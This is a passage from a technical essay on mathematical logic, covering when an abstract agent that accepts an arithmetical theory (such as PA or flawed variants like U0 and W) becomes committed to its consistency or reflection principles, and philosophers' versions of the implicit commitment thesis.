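- If the verdict settles on "not Σ1-sound", e halts on every input, so T(e) is Σ1-sound.
- If the verdict is "Σ1-sound" from stage m onwards, e runs forever on input m, so T(e) is not Σ1-sound.

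The procedure therefore either settles on the wrong verdict or changes its verdict forever. T(e) is consistent in both cases.

The agent can learn in this weaker way when its theory will collapse. It starts with the guess "never". If it finds a contradiction in S(40), it changes the guess to 40, and if it later finds one in S(12), to 12. The guess can only go down, so it eventually stops at the right answer. The agent therefore solves this problem "in the limit", a term that Gold's *Limiting recursion* introduced in the same journal issue as Putnam's paper. An agent that starts from W ends with the correct guess, "never", but is still not Σ1-sound.

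A halting oracle would help an agent, but would not let it fully decide whether its theory is Σ1-sound. *On the arithmetical complexity of models* states Joseph Shoenfield's limit lemma, which implies that programs with a halting oracle decide exactly the same properties as Putnam's procedures. An agent with such an oracle could check the halting claims its theory proves one by one, and would eventually find a false one if there were any. It would catch the error in W by asking the oracle whether the search for a contradiction in ZFC halts. But if every claim were true, the checking would never establish that the theory is Σ1-sound.

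The agent could not prove this from the oracle's answers either. Łełyk and Walsh use the fact that no consistent extension of T by true Σn+1 sentences proves nCon(T). For n = 1, suppose that T together with a true Σ2 sentence τ proved 1Con(T). T proves that a 1-consistent theory is consistent with every true Σ2 sentence, so T + τ would prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, be inconsistent. This applies to the oracle's answers because they are Σ1 and Π1 sentences, and the finitely many used in a proof can be combined into one Σ2 sentence.

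Without an oracle, the agent can keep a record of its theory's halting claims. It lists them in the order in which it proves them, runs all the programs at once, and makes a mark whenever the oldest unconfirmed claim is confirmed. If the theory is Σ1-sound, the agent makes infinitely many marks. Otherwise a false claim eventually becomes the oldest unconfirmed one, and the marks stop. In W, the claim that the search of ZFC succeeds will eventually stop the marks, but the agent cannot distinguish it from a true claim about a program that takes a very long time to halt.

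### Watching for new halting claims

By Smoryński's theorem, which Kogure and Kurahashi extend to the later rounds, a consistent theory that is not Σ1-sound gains new halting claims in every round. This seems to offer a sharper test, since a single halting claim that S1 proves and T does not would show that T is unsound.

To use this test, the agent must know that T has no proof of the claim. A search can find a T-proof if one exists, but it cannot show that none exists. Since T already proves every true claim of this kind, the agent could instead try to show that the claim is false, but that means showing that some program never halts.

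The agent's own theory also gives the wrong answer. By formalised Σ1-completeness, whenever S1 proves a halting claim, S1 also proves that T proves that claim. After one round from W, the agent proves that q halts and that W already proved this. The agent can search for that W-proof, but the search never ends because no such proof exists.

Failing to find a proof in an earlier theory is weak evidence of unsoundness, because the same thing happens in sound theories. For example, suppose a program checks every string of up to 10^1000 symbols and halts if none of them is a PA-proof of 0 = 1. PA + Con(PA) proves in a few lines that this program halts. PA proves it too, but the obvious proof traces the whole run and is far too long to write down. So an agent that starts from PA also acquires halting claims that it may never find a proof of in an earlier theory, even though all of them are true.

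### Counting rounds

The theories Uk show that no number of rounds of adding Con rules out a false halting claim, and the theories Mk show the same for uniform reflection.

The count also depends on whether the theory is consistent at each round, but the agent knows only that it has not found a contradiction yet. Suppose it starts from H(p), where p halts after more steps than anyone could run. The theory becomes inconsistent in round 1, but the agent may go through a million rounds before it finds a contradiction, and it would count all of them as successes.

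### Comparison with a stronger theory

ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it refutes the extra axioms of every Uk, Mk and Vn. An agent that searches for a sentence that its theory proves and ZFC refutes will eventually find one.

To detect a false halting claim, the agent only needs to trust that the theory it consults is consistent. Suppose T proves a Σ1 sentence θ, and C, another theory containing PA, refutes it. If C is consistent, then θ is false, because ¬θ is Π1 and a consistent theory containing PA proves only true Π1 sentences. This holds even if some of C's other theorems are false.

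However, T proves that C is inconsistent. T proves θ, so by formalised Σ1-completeness it proves that C proves θ, and it can also verify the C-proof of ¬θ. The same argument applies to any theory that could refute a false halting claim of T, so an agent that relies on T will conclude that C is at fault. The disagreement alone does not show which theory is wrong, because an inconsistent C would also refute θ. The agent needs a reason from outside T to believe that C is consistent.

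To detect a false Σ2 theorem, the agent has to trust more than the consistency of ZFC. V1 proves ¬1Con(PA), and ZFC refutes it by proving the Π2 sentence 1Con(PA), but a theory that is merely consistent can prove a false Π2 sentence. The agent therefore has to trust that ZFC is Σ1-sound, even though V1 proves that ZFC is not Σ1-sound.

A stronger theory may contain the same error. ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is much stronger than W, is consistent if ZFC is, and proves that W is sound. ZFC alone does not refute ¬Con(ZFC), so to detect the error the agent would need a theory that proves Con(ZFC), such as ZFC plus an axiom that an inaccessible cardinal (a kind of very large infinite set) exists.

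### When the agent knows what kind of error to look for

The agent can do better if it knows something about the form of its extra axioms. Suppose it knows that it added only Π1 sentences to PA. If one of them is false, the theory is inconsistent from the start, so a search for contradictions will eventually find one without any endorsement.

The agent can determine without a search whether a letterless axiom, one built only from ⊥, □ and the logical connectives, is true. Boolos notes that assuming PA is 1-consistent settles the truth of all such sentences. Let d be the greatest depth of nested boxes in the axiom. The axiom has the same truth value at every rank from d upwards, and it is true of the ordinary numbers exactly when it holds at rank d. The axiom of U3 is ⊥ preceded by four boxes. It holds at ranks 0 to 3 and fails at rank 4, so it is false. The agent must rely on this calculation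 rather than on its theory, because U3 contradicts the assumption that PA is 1-consistent.

Now suppose the agent gets its axioms from a program and knows only that the resulting theory is either sound or equivalent to one of U0, U1, ..., UK. After K + 1 rounds of Con, the theory is inconsistent if it was flawed and sound if it was not. One round of local reflection has the same effect and does not require the agent to know K. Under this assumption, soundness is no longer a Π2-complete question, and the agent can answer it with at most one change of verdict. The agent still cannot compute a time by which any change must have happened, even when K = 0, because every H(p) is either sound or equivalent to U0.

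The agent can know in advance how long it will take to find its error only if it knows something about the false claim itself. Suppose the agent that starts from W learns that if ZFC is inconsistent, some number below b codes a contradiction. It can then check every number below b. When it finds that none of them does, it can derive a contradiction in its own theory, so it has found its error in a known number of steps. But once the agent has done this calculation, the information about b is equivalent to Con(ZFC), the negation of its false axiom.

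## Whether accepting a theory obliges one to endorse it

According to the implicit commitment thesis, an agent that accepts a theory is already committed to its consistency or soundness. This conflicts with the assumption so far that the agent may accept its theory without endorsing it. If the thesis held for every theory, an agent that accepted U0 would be committed to Con(U0). Since U0 refutes Con(U0), the agent would then be committed to every sentence, even though U0 is consistent. To avoid this, defenders of the thesis have to restrict the theories it covers or weaken the commitment.

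### Which theories the thesis covers

Halbach compares several versions of the thesis. In Feferman's 1991 version, Gödel's theorems point to larger and larger systems whose acceptability is implicit in accepting the first. In Walter Dean's 2015 version, anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory S is thereby committed to further statements in the language of S that are independent of those axioms.

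Some theories don't fit the thesis. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, proves or refutes every sentence of its language, so none is independent of it. Some sentences are independent of U0, but Con(U0) is not one of them. Dean therefore limits the thesis to ω-consistent theories that have a computable list of axioms and contain elementary arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA.

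This excludes W, X, every Uk and every Vn, which are all ω-inconsistent. It does not exclude every theory that collapses. Let O be PA plus the false axiom "PA is ω-inconsistent". Gödel's second theorem also holds with ω-consistency in place of consistency, so O is ω-consistent. One round of uniform reflection gives S1 = O + RFN(O), which is consistent because an ω-consistent theory remains Σ2-sound after one round. The second round's additions include 2Con(S1), which contradicts O's false axiom.

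1. Suppose O is ω-inconsistent. Then for some formula φ, O proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but also proves that φ fails for some number.
2. "For every n, O proves φ(n)" is then a true Π2 sentence. Together with RFN(O), it implies that φ holds for every number, so S1 is inconsistent with it.
3. Therefore, if S1 is 2-consistent, O is ω-consistent, and so is PA, which is part of O. PA can carry out this argument.

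So O meets Dean's condition but still becomes inconsistent in round 2. Dean could reply that the condition must hold again in each round. S1 is ω-inconsistent (otherwise the second round would have preserved consistency too), so the thesis would then oblige the agent to accept the first round but not the second.

Halbach objects that the believer must be able to determine whether a theory meets the conditions. ω-consistency does not meet this requirement. Each theory T(e) from the previous section is ω-consistent exactly when it is Σ1-sound, so no procedure can correctly determine which of these theories are ω-consistent, even if it can change its verdict finitely many times.

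Halbach therefore sets a stricter standard for acceptance, rather than requiring a theory to be consistent, ω-consistent or sound. To accept a theory in his sense, people have to use it, rely on it as a theory of formulas and proofs, and be willing to call its sentences true without qualification. Treating U0 as a description of a non-standard model doesn't meet this standard. If the thesis is right, anyone who does accept U0 risks an implicit commitment to a contradiction.

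### Brauer's argument from certainty

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) applies the thesis to theories of which a person is mathematically certain, meaning that there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them. Philosophical doubts about whether numbers exist do not make "1 + 1 = 2" uncertain in this sense. When a probabilistic test finds a number to be prime, there are still grounds for doubt because the test has a known error rate. Brauer's example of a mathematically certain theory is Robinson arithmetic, which has a few basic axioms about addition and multiplication but no induction.

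The argument for local reflection has two premises.

1. It is certain that if the axioms of S hold and S proves φ, then φ holds.
2. If "ψ implies θ" is certain and ψ is certain, then θ is certain.

By the first premise, it is certain that the axioms of S imply "if S proves φ, then φ". If the axioms are certain, then by the second premise this local reflection axiom is certain too. Brauer calls the commitment implicit because the person can have it without a theory of truth, or even the ability to state the argument.

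For U0, the argument implies that no one can be certain of the axioms. Someone who was certain of them would also be certain of U0's theorem "U0 proves 0 = 1". By the argument, they would also be certain of "if U0 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so of 0 = 1, which no one can be certain of. The thesis therefore never applies to U0.

W does not refute its own reflection axioms, so this argument does not exclude it. Whether anyone could be certain of W depends on what counts as a ground for doubt. If an axiom's falsity is enough, people can be certain only of true theories. If the person must have some evidence against the axiom, then someone with misleading evidence might be certain of W, and the thesis would commit them to axioms that cause drift.

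Brauer also requires the person to recognise the description of S used in "S proves φ" as a description of the axioms they accept. This blocks tricks such as PA*, whose axioms are those of PA, plus 0 = 1 if some number fails a check. Someone who accepts PA need not recognise its axioms under that description, so accepting PA does not commit them to Con(PA*).

The argument covers only local reflection, and Brauer stays neutral about the uniform and global kinds. To get uniform reflection, a person would apparently also have to know that every number has a numeral, which rules out non-standard numbers. This matters for V1 because adding local reflection never makes it inconsistent, while adding uniform reflection does so in the first round.

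One objection is that the thesis is trivial if it covers only weak theories whose soundness we can already prove in stronger ones. Brauer replies that the stronger theory may be less certain than the reflection principle. If S is certain, so is S plus its local reflection axioms. So no one can be certain that a given computable list of axioms proves exactly the certain sentences. If someone were, the list's consistency would also be certain, but the list would not prove it.

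The argument is harder to extend to theories that people merely have good reason to believe. It relies on the idea that justification passes from axioms to whatever they imply. If S is inconsistent, it implies 0 = 1, which no one could justifiably believe. So no one could justifiably believe an inconsistent theory, however well hidden the contradiction. Brauer finds this conclusion too strong for any ordinary notion of justification.

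### Entitlement without proof

Leon Horsten's 2021 defence covers more theories. On this view, doing mathematics in S presupposes a reflection principle for S, and people who do so are entitled to believe the principle without proving it. Brauer regards this conclusion as weaker, because entitlement is weaker than justification.

Halbach thinks Horsten states the thesis too boldly, and he offers U0 as a counterexample. He adds that soundness proofs are not trivial, since people have made bad mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic. He would not accept Horsten's shortcut in a logic exam. A defender could reply that the entitlement holds only by default, so it lapses when there is evidence against the principle. U0's proof of its own inconsistency would then cancel the entitlement to Con(U0).

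In *Reflecting on believability*, Głowacki and Łełyk (2024) distinguish two readings of the thesis. Horsten reads it as permitting a person to accept the further statements, while Dean reads it as requiring them to. An agent that is only permitted to endorse its theory does nothing wrong by declining.

### Axioms for commitment

In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai axiomatise commitment itself, using two principles for the commitments of an arithmetical theory.

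- Invariance: suppose a fast program turns every proof in S′ into a proof of the same sentence in S, and a weak theory of arithmetic proves that it does. Then every commitment of S′ is also a commitment of S.
- Reflection: if the weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of S, then "for every x, φ(x)" is a commitment of S.

Invariance and Reflection together yield uniform reflection, though each is weak on its own. Invariance is compatible with S having no commitments beyond its theorems. For a theory like PA, whose axioms fall under schemes, a conservative extension can satisfy Reflection.

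1. Choose a formula φ. For any numbers y and x, S proves "if y codes an S-proof of φ(x), then φ(x)". If y does code such a proof, S proves φ(x). If it doesn't, a finite calculation in S shows this.
2. Let S′ be S with all these statements as additional axioms. By Reflection, S′ has the commitment "for all y and x, if y codes an S-proof of φ(x), then φ(x)". This is the uniform reflection axiom for φ.
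3. Since S already proves the additional axioms, a program can turn proofs in S′ into proofs in S. By Invariance, the uniform reflection axiom is a commitment of S.

The two principles require nothing more than this, because S + RFN(S) satisfies both. The theory can be iterated, and Łełyk and Nicolai use iterated commitments to justify transfinite rounds of uniform reflection.

The argument does not assume that S is consistent or sound, so it commits anyone who accepts U0 to a contradiction. When φ is 0 = 1, the additional axioms amount to "0 does not code a U0-proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a U0-proof of 0 = 1" and so on. U0 proves all of these, and Reflection then gives Con(U0). But an agent that accepts U0 has reason to reject this step, because U0 also proves that some number does code such a proof. The agent would therefore accept Reflection only if it gave up U0, which is ω-inconsistent.

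Łełyk and Nicolai's informal version of the thesis, which Halbach quotes from their 2022 paper, applies to people justified in believing a consistent theory. U0 is consistent, so this version avoids the problem only if no one could be justified in believing U0.

### What counts as believable

Cezary Cieśliński proposed another approach in 2017, using a predicate for sentences that are believable. A simplified system shows how such a predicate can lead from a theory to its reflection principles. It has three principles:

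- Every theorem of S is believable.
- If φ and "if φ then ψ" are believable, so is ψ.
- If the agent proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all believable, it may conclude that "for every x, φ(x)" is believable.

By step 1 of the previous argument, S proves "if y codes an S-proof of φ(x), then φ(x)" for each y and x, and the agent can verify this. All these statements are therefore believable, and by the third principle, so is uniform reflection for φ. To accept uniform reflection, the agent still needs a step from "φ is believable" to φ.

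Suppose S is U0. U0 proves that it proves every sentence, so the agent concludes that every sentence is believable, including 0 = 1. The system remains consistent, since all three principles hold if "believable" applies to every sentence. It becomes inconsistent only if the agent automatically accepts whatever it finds believable. If the agent first checks for reasons not to, the proof that 0 = 1 is believable is a very good reason.

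Głowacki and Łełyk analyse the proof theory of Cieśliński's system and relate it to iterated reflection over the base theory. They argue that their results favour the system over the main competing accounts of implicit commitment. But they also find that it fails to support the view that truth is an epistemically light notion, which was one of its purposes. Critics of that view argue that a light notion of truth should not let us prove new things about other subjects, and a generalised form of this argument applies to Cieśliński's system.

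### Positions that justify one theory and no more

Dean's main objection to the thesis is that some views of mathematics are epistemically stable, meaning that they give a coherent reason to accept a theory without obliging anyone to accept statements the theory does not prove. His first example is William Tait's analysis of finitism, the view that mathematics should deal only with finite objects and constructions. Tait argues that the finitist can prove exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic. Adding uniform reflection to that theory gives all of PA, so if the finitist had to endorse the theory, finitism would not be epistemically stable.

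His second example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures everything we can see to be true directly from our grasp of the natural numbers. On this view, we can know Con(PA), but only by using concepts that go beyond arithmetic, such as provability in a formal system.

Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, add the case of Edward Nelson, who doubted that 2ⁿ exists for every number n. They show that over a weak theory suited to Nelson's view, uniform reflection for pure logic, without any arithmetical axioms, is enough to give full induction. The proof uses the same idea as the one for primitive recursive arithmetic but needs shorter derivations, because the weak theory can't handle derivations with m steps for every number m. Full induction then proves that 2ⁿ always exists, so endorsing logic would commit Nelson to the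 claim he doubted.

Brauer replies to Dean's two examples separately. Tait's finitist has no general concept of a function, and so can accept each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic but cannot grasp the theory as a whole. Brauer's thesis covers only theories that a person accepts under a description, so it does not apply to the finitist. On Isaacson's example, Brauer concedes that a creature without the concept of proof could understand the numbers well enough to accept PA, and that it would not be committed to reflection. Brauer therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have the concept, including humans.

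Dean also objects that reflection principles are equivalent to strong forms of transfinite induction, and that it is implausible for these to be implicit in accepting PA. Brauer does not find this implausible and regards the disagreement as a clash of intuitions.

### A smaller commitment

Nicolai and Piazza try to reconcile stable positions with the thesis. They divide commitment into a fixed part, the semantic core, and a part that depends on why someone accepts the theory. The core of S adds a truth predicate with compositional axioms and the statement that all the non-logical axioms of S are true, but it does not extend induction to formulas that contain the truth predicate. Graham Leigh proved that the core is conservative over every S that contains elementary arithmetic, meaning that it proves nothing new in the language of S.

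The core is therefore safe even for U0. An agent that adds it can prove that every axiom of U0 is true, that modus ponens preserves truth, that U0 proves 0 = 1, and that "0 = 1" is not true. The agent cannot combine these into a contradiction by following the supposed proof line by line, because that would require induction for statements about truth, which the core does not include.

The core might seem artificial, because it includes neither Con(S) nor the statement that everything provable by logic is true. Nicolai and Piazza reply that a person may still have reasons to accept these statements, but that those reasons come from outside the core. Isaacson, for instance, can accept Con(PA) on the basis of infinitary mathematics without treating it as implicit in PA. Feferman accepted induction for any new vocabulary, including the truth predicate, so the variable part of his commitment was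 large.

Nicolai and Piazza do not let the whole commitment depend on a person's philosophical position. One reason is that someone might accept every theory that PA can interpret, meaning every theory whose theorems can be translated into theorems of PA. By a result of Feferman's, PA can interpret U0, so this person would accept ¬Con(PA), while others who accept PA also accept Con(PA). A purely relative notion of commitment would count both as legitimate. Nicolai and Piazza instead require the principles involved to be true.

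Halbach reports that Maciej Głowacki and Matteo Zicchetti give consistency as their example of a commitment in the abstract of a 2026 paper on epistemic stability. For a stable position, whether Con(S) is acceptable and whether it is obligatory are separate questions. Isaacson can accept Con(PA) for independent reasons and keep PA. But someone who regarded U0 as a complete account of arithmetic could not accept Con(U0) for any reason without giving up U0.

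### Halbach's overthinking objection

Halbach also argues that the thesis may rule out theories we have good reason to accept. If accepting a reasonable theory can commit someone to every sentence, they would have to check that the theory and all the theories reflection leads to are consistent. Halbach calls this the overthinking objection. His examples are the truth theories RL(0) and IRT, which prove no false arithmetic but become inconsistent under reflection. U0 does not support the objection, because U0 is not a reasonable theory.

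Halbach considers two replies. A defender of the thesis could say that these theories are as unreasonable as U0, but would then need to explain what makes a theory unreasonable. For IRT, the defender could also allow reflection only through compositional truth axioms, which do no harm there. Halbach leaves the objection open and asks for more examples and a sharper statement of the thesis.

He himself suspects that implicit commitment is a delusion. He suggests that when we accept a theory, we quickly assume that some structure satisfies it, or we add a theory of truth. We then construct an informal proof of soundness and forget that we used these additional resources. When the theory is less familiar, we become less confident, and it is unclear which resources we would need. Nicolai and Piazza report that Jean-Yves Girard similarly denies that reflection has any epistemological value, because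 it relies on prior agreement about which axioms and rules to believe.

Brauer could answer that the argument from certainty uses no theory of truth. But its first premise is that whatever S proves from axioms that hold also holds, and Halbach could say that this premise brings in the additional resource.

Compositional truth with full induction exposes the error in U0 but not the one in W. ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves W sound, but it contains the same false axiom as W. So stating the additional resources explicitly does not guarantee that they are any better than the theory they support.

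### Using a theory without believing it

The thesis usually concerns people who accept a theory as a foundation. In *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) ask what follows when someone accepts a theory only as a tool. Their case study is William Reinhardt's instrumentalist view of KF, a theory of truth with theorems that are not true by its own standard. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, instrumental acceptance still brings commitments, but weaker ones than foundational acceptance.

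An agent could, for example, use U0 to find true Π1 sentences without believing ¬Con(PA). This requires the agent to believe Con(U0), but it can add that statement to PA, the theory it believes, rather than to U0, and so avoid the contradiction.

### Reasons to stop

The next table applies these views to an agent that accepts U0 or W. The entries for Brauer's view assume that the agent is not certain of W, and those for believability use the simplified system.

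| View | Agent that accepts U0 | Agent that accepts W |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's restricted thesis | no obligation to endorse | no obligation to endorse |
| Brauer's certainty | no commitment | no commitment |
| Horsten's entitlement, if it holds by default | permission lapses | may endorse, and drifts |
| Łełyk and Nicolai's axioms | must endorse, and collapses | must endorse, and drifts |
| Believability | finds that 0 = 1 is believable | finds reflection believable, with no warning |
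| Semantic core only | adds no new arithmetic | adds no new arithmetic |
| Epistemic stability | may stop at U0 | may stop at W |

Dean's and Brauer's conditions excuse the agent from endorsing W, but the agent may not be able to tell that they do, because it cannot recognise that W is ω-inconsistent and may wrongly take itself to be certain. A default entitlement and a check on what is believable give usable warnings only for theories like U0, whose defect the agent can prove.

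Epistemic stability is the only reason to stop adding reflection principles that doesn't depend on finding a defect. The agent stops because its justification for the axioms extends no further, whether or not the theory is sound. An agent that stops at PA for this reason does not accept the true sentence Con(PA) unless it has other grounds for it. An agent that stops at W keeps spending resources on the search for a contradiction in ZFC, but it never starts spending them on q.

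## Rules for endorsing less

An agent can avoid both collapse and drift by declining every endorsement, but formal work suggests less drastic rules. The agent can limit the level of soundness it adds, require a soundness proof before endorsing a theory, extend its theory only along orderings it has proved well-founded, or keep its endorsements separate from the theory they endorse.

### Limiting the level of soundness

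Under this rule, the agent adds mCon(T) only if it has grounds from outside T for trusting that T is Σm+1-sound. The addition is safe only if T is sound at this level, which is one above the level of the endorsement.

Matching the levels exactly fails for W and V1. ZFC proves Con(W), since if W were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(ZFC) and hence its own consistency. An agent that trusts ZFC so has excellent grounds for adding Con(W) to W, but adding it makes the agent drift. The agent has equally good grounds for 1Con(V1), but adding it to V1 produces an inconsistent theory.

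With the extra level in place, the agent may add Con to V1, which is Σ1-sound, and may add nothing to U0, Uk or W. However, the agent's safety depends on how good its grounds are, and the rule does not protect it if it wrongly believes that W is Σ1-sound.

Local reflection, Rfn(T), covers sentences of every complexity, while Rfn_Γ(T) contains only the axioms about sentences in a class Γ. By Beklemishev's conservation theorem, T + Rfn(T) and T + Rfn_Γ(T) prove the same Γ sentences when Γ is Σn or Πn+1 for n ≥ 1. Beklemishev used provability logic, but Kogure and Kurahashi give a direct proof. Suppose T proves a Γ sentence γ with the help of one reflection axiom, "if T proves φ, then φ".

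1. The axiom holds if T does not prove φ. So T proves "T proves φ, or γ".
2. The axiom also holds if φ does. So T proves "if φ, then γ", and hence "if T proves φ, then T proves γ".
3. Combining these, T proves "T proves γ, or γ".
4. The reflection axiom for γ belongs to Rfn_Γ(T), and it turns this into γ.

The same method works for a proof that uses several axioms, when applied to disjunctions such as "T proves φ, or γ". These disjunctions must also belong to Γ, so Γ has to include the Σ1 sentences. This excludes Π1, where the theorem fails because local reflection for Π1 sentences is equivalent to Con(T), while full local reflection also proves the consistency of T + Con(T).

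Since "0 = 1" is a Σ1 sentence, the theorem implies that whenever full local reflection makes a theory inconsistent, local reflection for Σ1 sentences does too. Even with this restriction, every Uk becomes inconsistent in the first round, and W acquires exactly the same false halting claims as under the full scheme.

The limit protects an agent that later gives up a false theorem. Suppose T is Σn-sound but proves a false sentence θ at a higher level. An agent that gives up θ but keeps Rfn(T) can prove θ again, as happened with W and ¬Con(ZFC). Every axiom of Rfn_Σn(T) is true, so an agent that kept within the limit can go back to PA, keep these axioms, and have a sound theory. By Beklemishev's theorem, the agent lost no Σn theorems by keeping within the limit. For n = 1 the theorem extends to Boolean combinations of Σ1 sentences, so the agent lost no consistency statements either.

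This result depends on the ordinary notion of proof. Kogure and Kurahashi construct a version of Rosser's "consistency-minded" proofs under which restricting the scheme to any class Σn or Πn loses some Π1 sentence that the full scheme proves.

The limit does reduce what the agent can prove when it uses uniform reflection. If it starts from PA and adds only mCon, it never proves the true sentence (m+1)Con(PA), however many rounds it goes through, because PA plus all the true Πm+1 sentences does not prove it. Over elementary arithmetic, the weak fragment of PA mentioned earlier, the loss can be measured by how much induction the agent lacks. Cordón–Franco and colleagues cite results of Daniel Leivant and Beklemishev that adding (n+1)Con to this fragment gives exactly induction for Σn formulas, for every n ≥ 1. An agent that stops after one round of 2Con thus has induction for Σ1 formulas but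 not for all Σ2 formulas.

The agent could also weaken Con itself. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* discusses "slow consistency", which Sy Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced. Slow consistency is the statement that the fragment of PA with Σx induction is consistent for every x at which a certain function is defined. The function grows so fast that PA cannot prove it is defined everywhere. PA plus slow consistency does not prove Con(PA), so U0 remains consistent when the agent adds slow consistency for U0. But the proof of Smoryński's theorem also works for slow consistency, so the agent drifts instead of collapsing.

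### Demanding a soundness proof

A more cautious agent endorses S only after proving that S is sound, and for this it needs a theory of truth. The theory CT(S), in Halbach's notation, contains the axioms of S, a truth predicate for the sentences of S, and the compositional axioms. Its induction scheme also covers formulas that contain "true". CT(PA) proves that PA is consistent:

1. Every induction axiom of PA is true. For any formula φ, "φ(x) is true" is a property of x, so induction applies to it. A single induction axiom about truth covers every φ at once.
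2. The other axioms of PA are true, and the rules of logic lead only from true sentences to true ones.
3. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every PA-proof is true.
4. "0 = 1" is not true, so no PA-proof ends with it.

CT(U0) contains CT(PA) and the axiom ¬Con(PA), so it is inconsistent, and the agent finds the flaw in U0 before endorsing anything.

The test needs both compositional axioms and induction for truth. Beklemishev and Pakhomov point out that a truth predicate with full induction is still conservative over PA if its only other axioms are the equivalences between φ(x) and "φ(x) is true" for each formula. U0 therefore passes a test based on those axioms. It also passes if the truth axioms are compositional but induction doesn't extend to formulas containing the truth predicate. One reason is a theorem of Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan, which Łełyk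 cites. In some non-standard models of these axioms, a disjunction that repeats "0 = 1" a non-standard number of times counts as true.

Ruling out such disjunctions is enough to restore the test. Łełyk, Cieśliński and Bartosz Wcisło showed that if the agent adds to the compositional axioms the principle that every true disjunction, however long, has a true member, the result is equivalent to global reflection for PA. Induction for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded is also equivalent to it, as is the statement that everything provable by pure logic is true.

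If S is PA plus a single sentence θ, then CT(S) is CT(PA) plus θ, so S passes the test exactly when CT(PA) does not refute θ. CT(PA) proves everything that finitely many rounds of uniform reflection on PA would prove, so it refutes the extra axioms of every Uk, Vn and Mk. All of these theories therefore fail the test, including those that would pass a million rounds of Con.

W passes because the agent checks its false axiom, ¬Con(ZFC), against a theory that contains the same axiom. For any particular sentence, CT(W) proves that the sentence is true if and only if it holds, so it proves that ¬Con(ZFC) is true. The rest of the argument for PA then works as before, and CT(W) proves that every theorem of W is true. No contradiction follows, because ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) can define truth for arithmetic and prove all the axioms of CT(W). X passes for a similar reason.

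Taking the test can itself do harm. CT(W) proves Con(W), so it also proves that the program q halts. An agent that accepts the truth theory CT(W) to get its soundness proof has therefore already drifted, even if it has added no reflection axioms.

A theory whose arithmetical theorems are all true never fails this test by contradiction, because the ordinary notion of truth satisfies the compositional axioms. But the agent may not get the soundness proof it wants. It doesn't get one for IRT>0, which is fortunate because global reflection would cause a collapse.

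The larger drawback is that the agent must trust more than its base theory. CT(PA) is stronger than PA, and Halbach says he does not know how to obtain reflection principles without some additional resources. An agent that trusts only PA gets no soundness proof from this rule, so the rule lets it endorse nothing.

### Extending only along proved well-orderings

Beyond the finite rounds, the agent can require a proof that an ordering is well-founded before following it. Logicians call the resulting sequences of theories autonomous progressions. PA has no variables for sets of numbers, so well-foundedness cannot be fully expressed in its language. The usual substitute is transfinite induction along the ordering for each arithmetical property.

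For an agent that starts from PA, the rule blocks the bad orderings described earlier. To use Turing's notation for a Π1 sentence, the agent would first have to prove that sentence. It can't use the ordering built from ¬Con(ZFC). PA plus transfinite induction along that ordering proves ¬Con(ZFC), so no sound theory proves the induction.

Halbach says that, starting from PA, the agent can still iterate at least through all levels below ε₀. He also states a theorem, which he tentatively credits to Feferman, about how far the process leads. Autonomous uniform reflection gives the arithmetical theorems of a hierarchy with any finite number of truth predicates. With truth theories in place of uniform reflection, the hierarchy extends to every level below Γ₀, a much larger ordinal. Feferman and Kurt Schütte identified Γ₀ in the 1960s as the limit of their account of predicative reasoning.

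The rule fails when the base theory is flawed. Let D be the set of numbers n such that no number up to n codes a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1, ordered with larger numbers first. A program can decide both membership and order. If ZFC is consistent, D contains every number, and 0, 1, 2 and so on is an infinite descending sequence. But W proves that some number codes such a proof. If c is the least such number, D consists of the numbers below c, so it is finite and its order is well-founded. W can therefore prove transfinite induction along D for every arithmetical property, and the rule lets the agent proceed.

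Let G(n) be W plus uniform reflection for G(m), for every m in D above n. According to W, the process of adding reflection starts with G(c−1), which is W itself, and reaches G(0) after c−1 rounds. In reality, the process has no start, because G(0) endorses G(1), which endorses G(2), and so on without end, much as in Visser's sequence.

The agent does not collapse, because ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) also proves that D is finite and that every G(n) is sound. It drifts further than any finite number of rounds would take it, although it believes that it got there in finitely many steps. Each G(n) contains W and endorses G(n+1), so G(1) contains every theory the agent could reach from W in finitely many rounds. By Smoryński's theorem, G(0) proves a false halting claim that G(1) does not prove.

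The rule can also stop the agent from using an ordering that would have revealed its mistake. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* reports Kreisel's observation that induction along a suitably unusual presentation of ω, the order type of the ordinary numbers, can prove the consistency of any reasonable theory. For ZFC, we can order the numbers as usual until we reach a number c that codes a proof of a contradiction, then place c and all later numbers after the rest, in reverse order.

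If ZFC is consistent, no numbers are reversed and this is the ordinary order. Otherwise, let c be the least number that codes a contradiction. Consider the property "no number up to x codes a contradiction". Every number below c has it, and every number from c onwards has a predecessor in the new order that lacks it. So the property holds at a number whenever it holds at all its predecessors, and transfinite induction gives Con(ZFC). Adding this induction to W would produce a contradiction and expose the false axiom. But the agent rejects the ordering because W proves that it has an infinite descent.

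Published definitions differ over which orderings can be used to iterate reflection. *Axiomatizing provable n-provability* (2018) requires the ordering to be well-founded in the standard model of arithmetic, regardless of what any theory proves about it. Pakhomov and Walsh require only a proof that the ordering is linear, because formal theories often cannot prove or even express well-foundedness. Actual well-foundedness is the condition that protects a sound theory, but no program can check it.

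The agent gives up the routes that Turing's and Feferman's completeness theorems offered to every true Π1 sentence and every true arithmetical sentence, respectively. An agent with a fixed method of choosing orderings could not have reached them all anyway. Pakhomov and colleagues similarly note that no single computable notation can yield every true Π1 sentence, since the resulting theory would still have a computable list of axioms. Turing thought his completeness theorem was "of no value" as a source of knowledge, since choosing the notation for a theorem already assumes that the theorem is true.

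### Keeping endorsements separate

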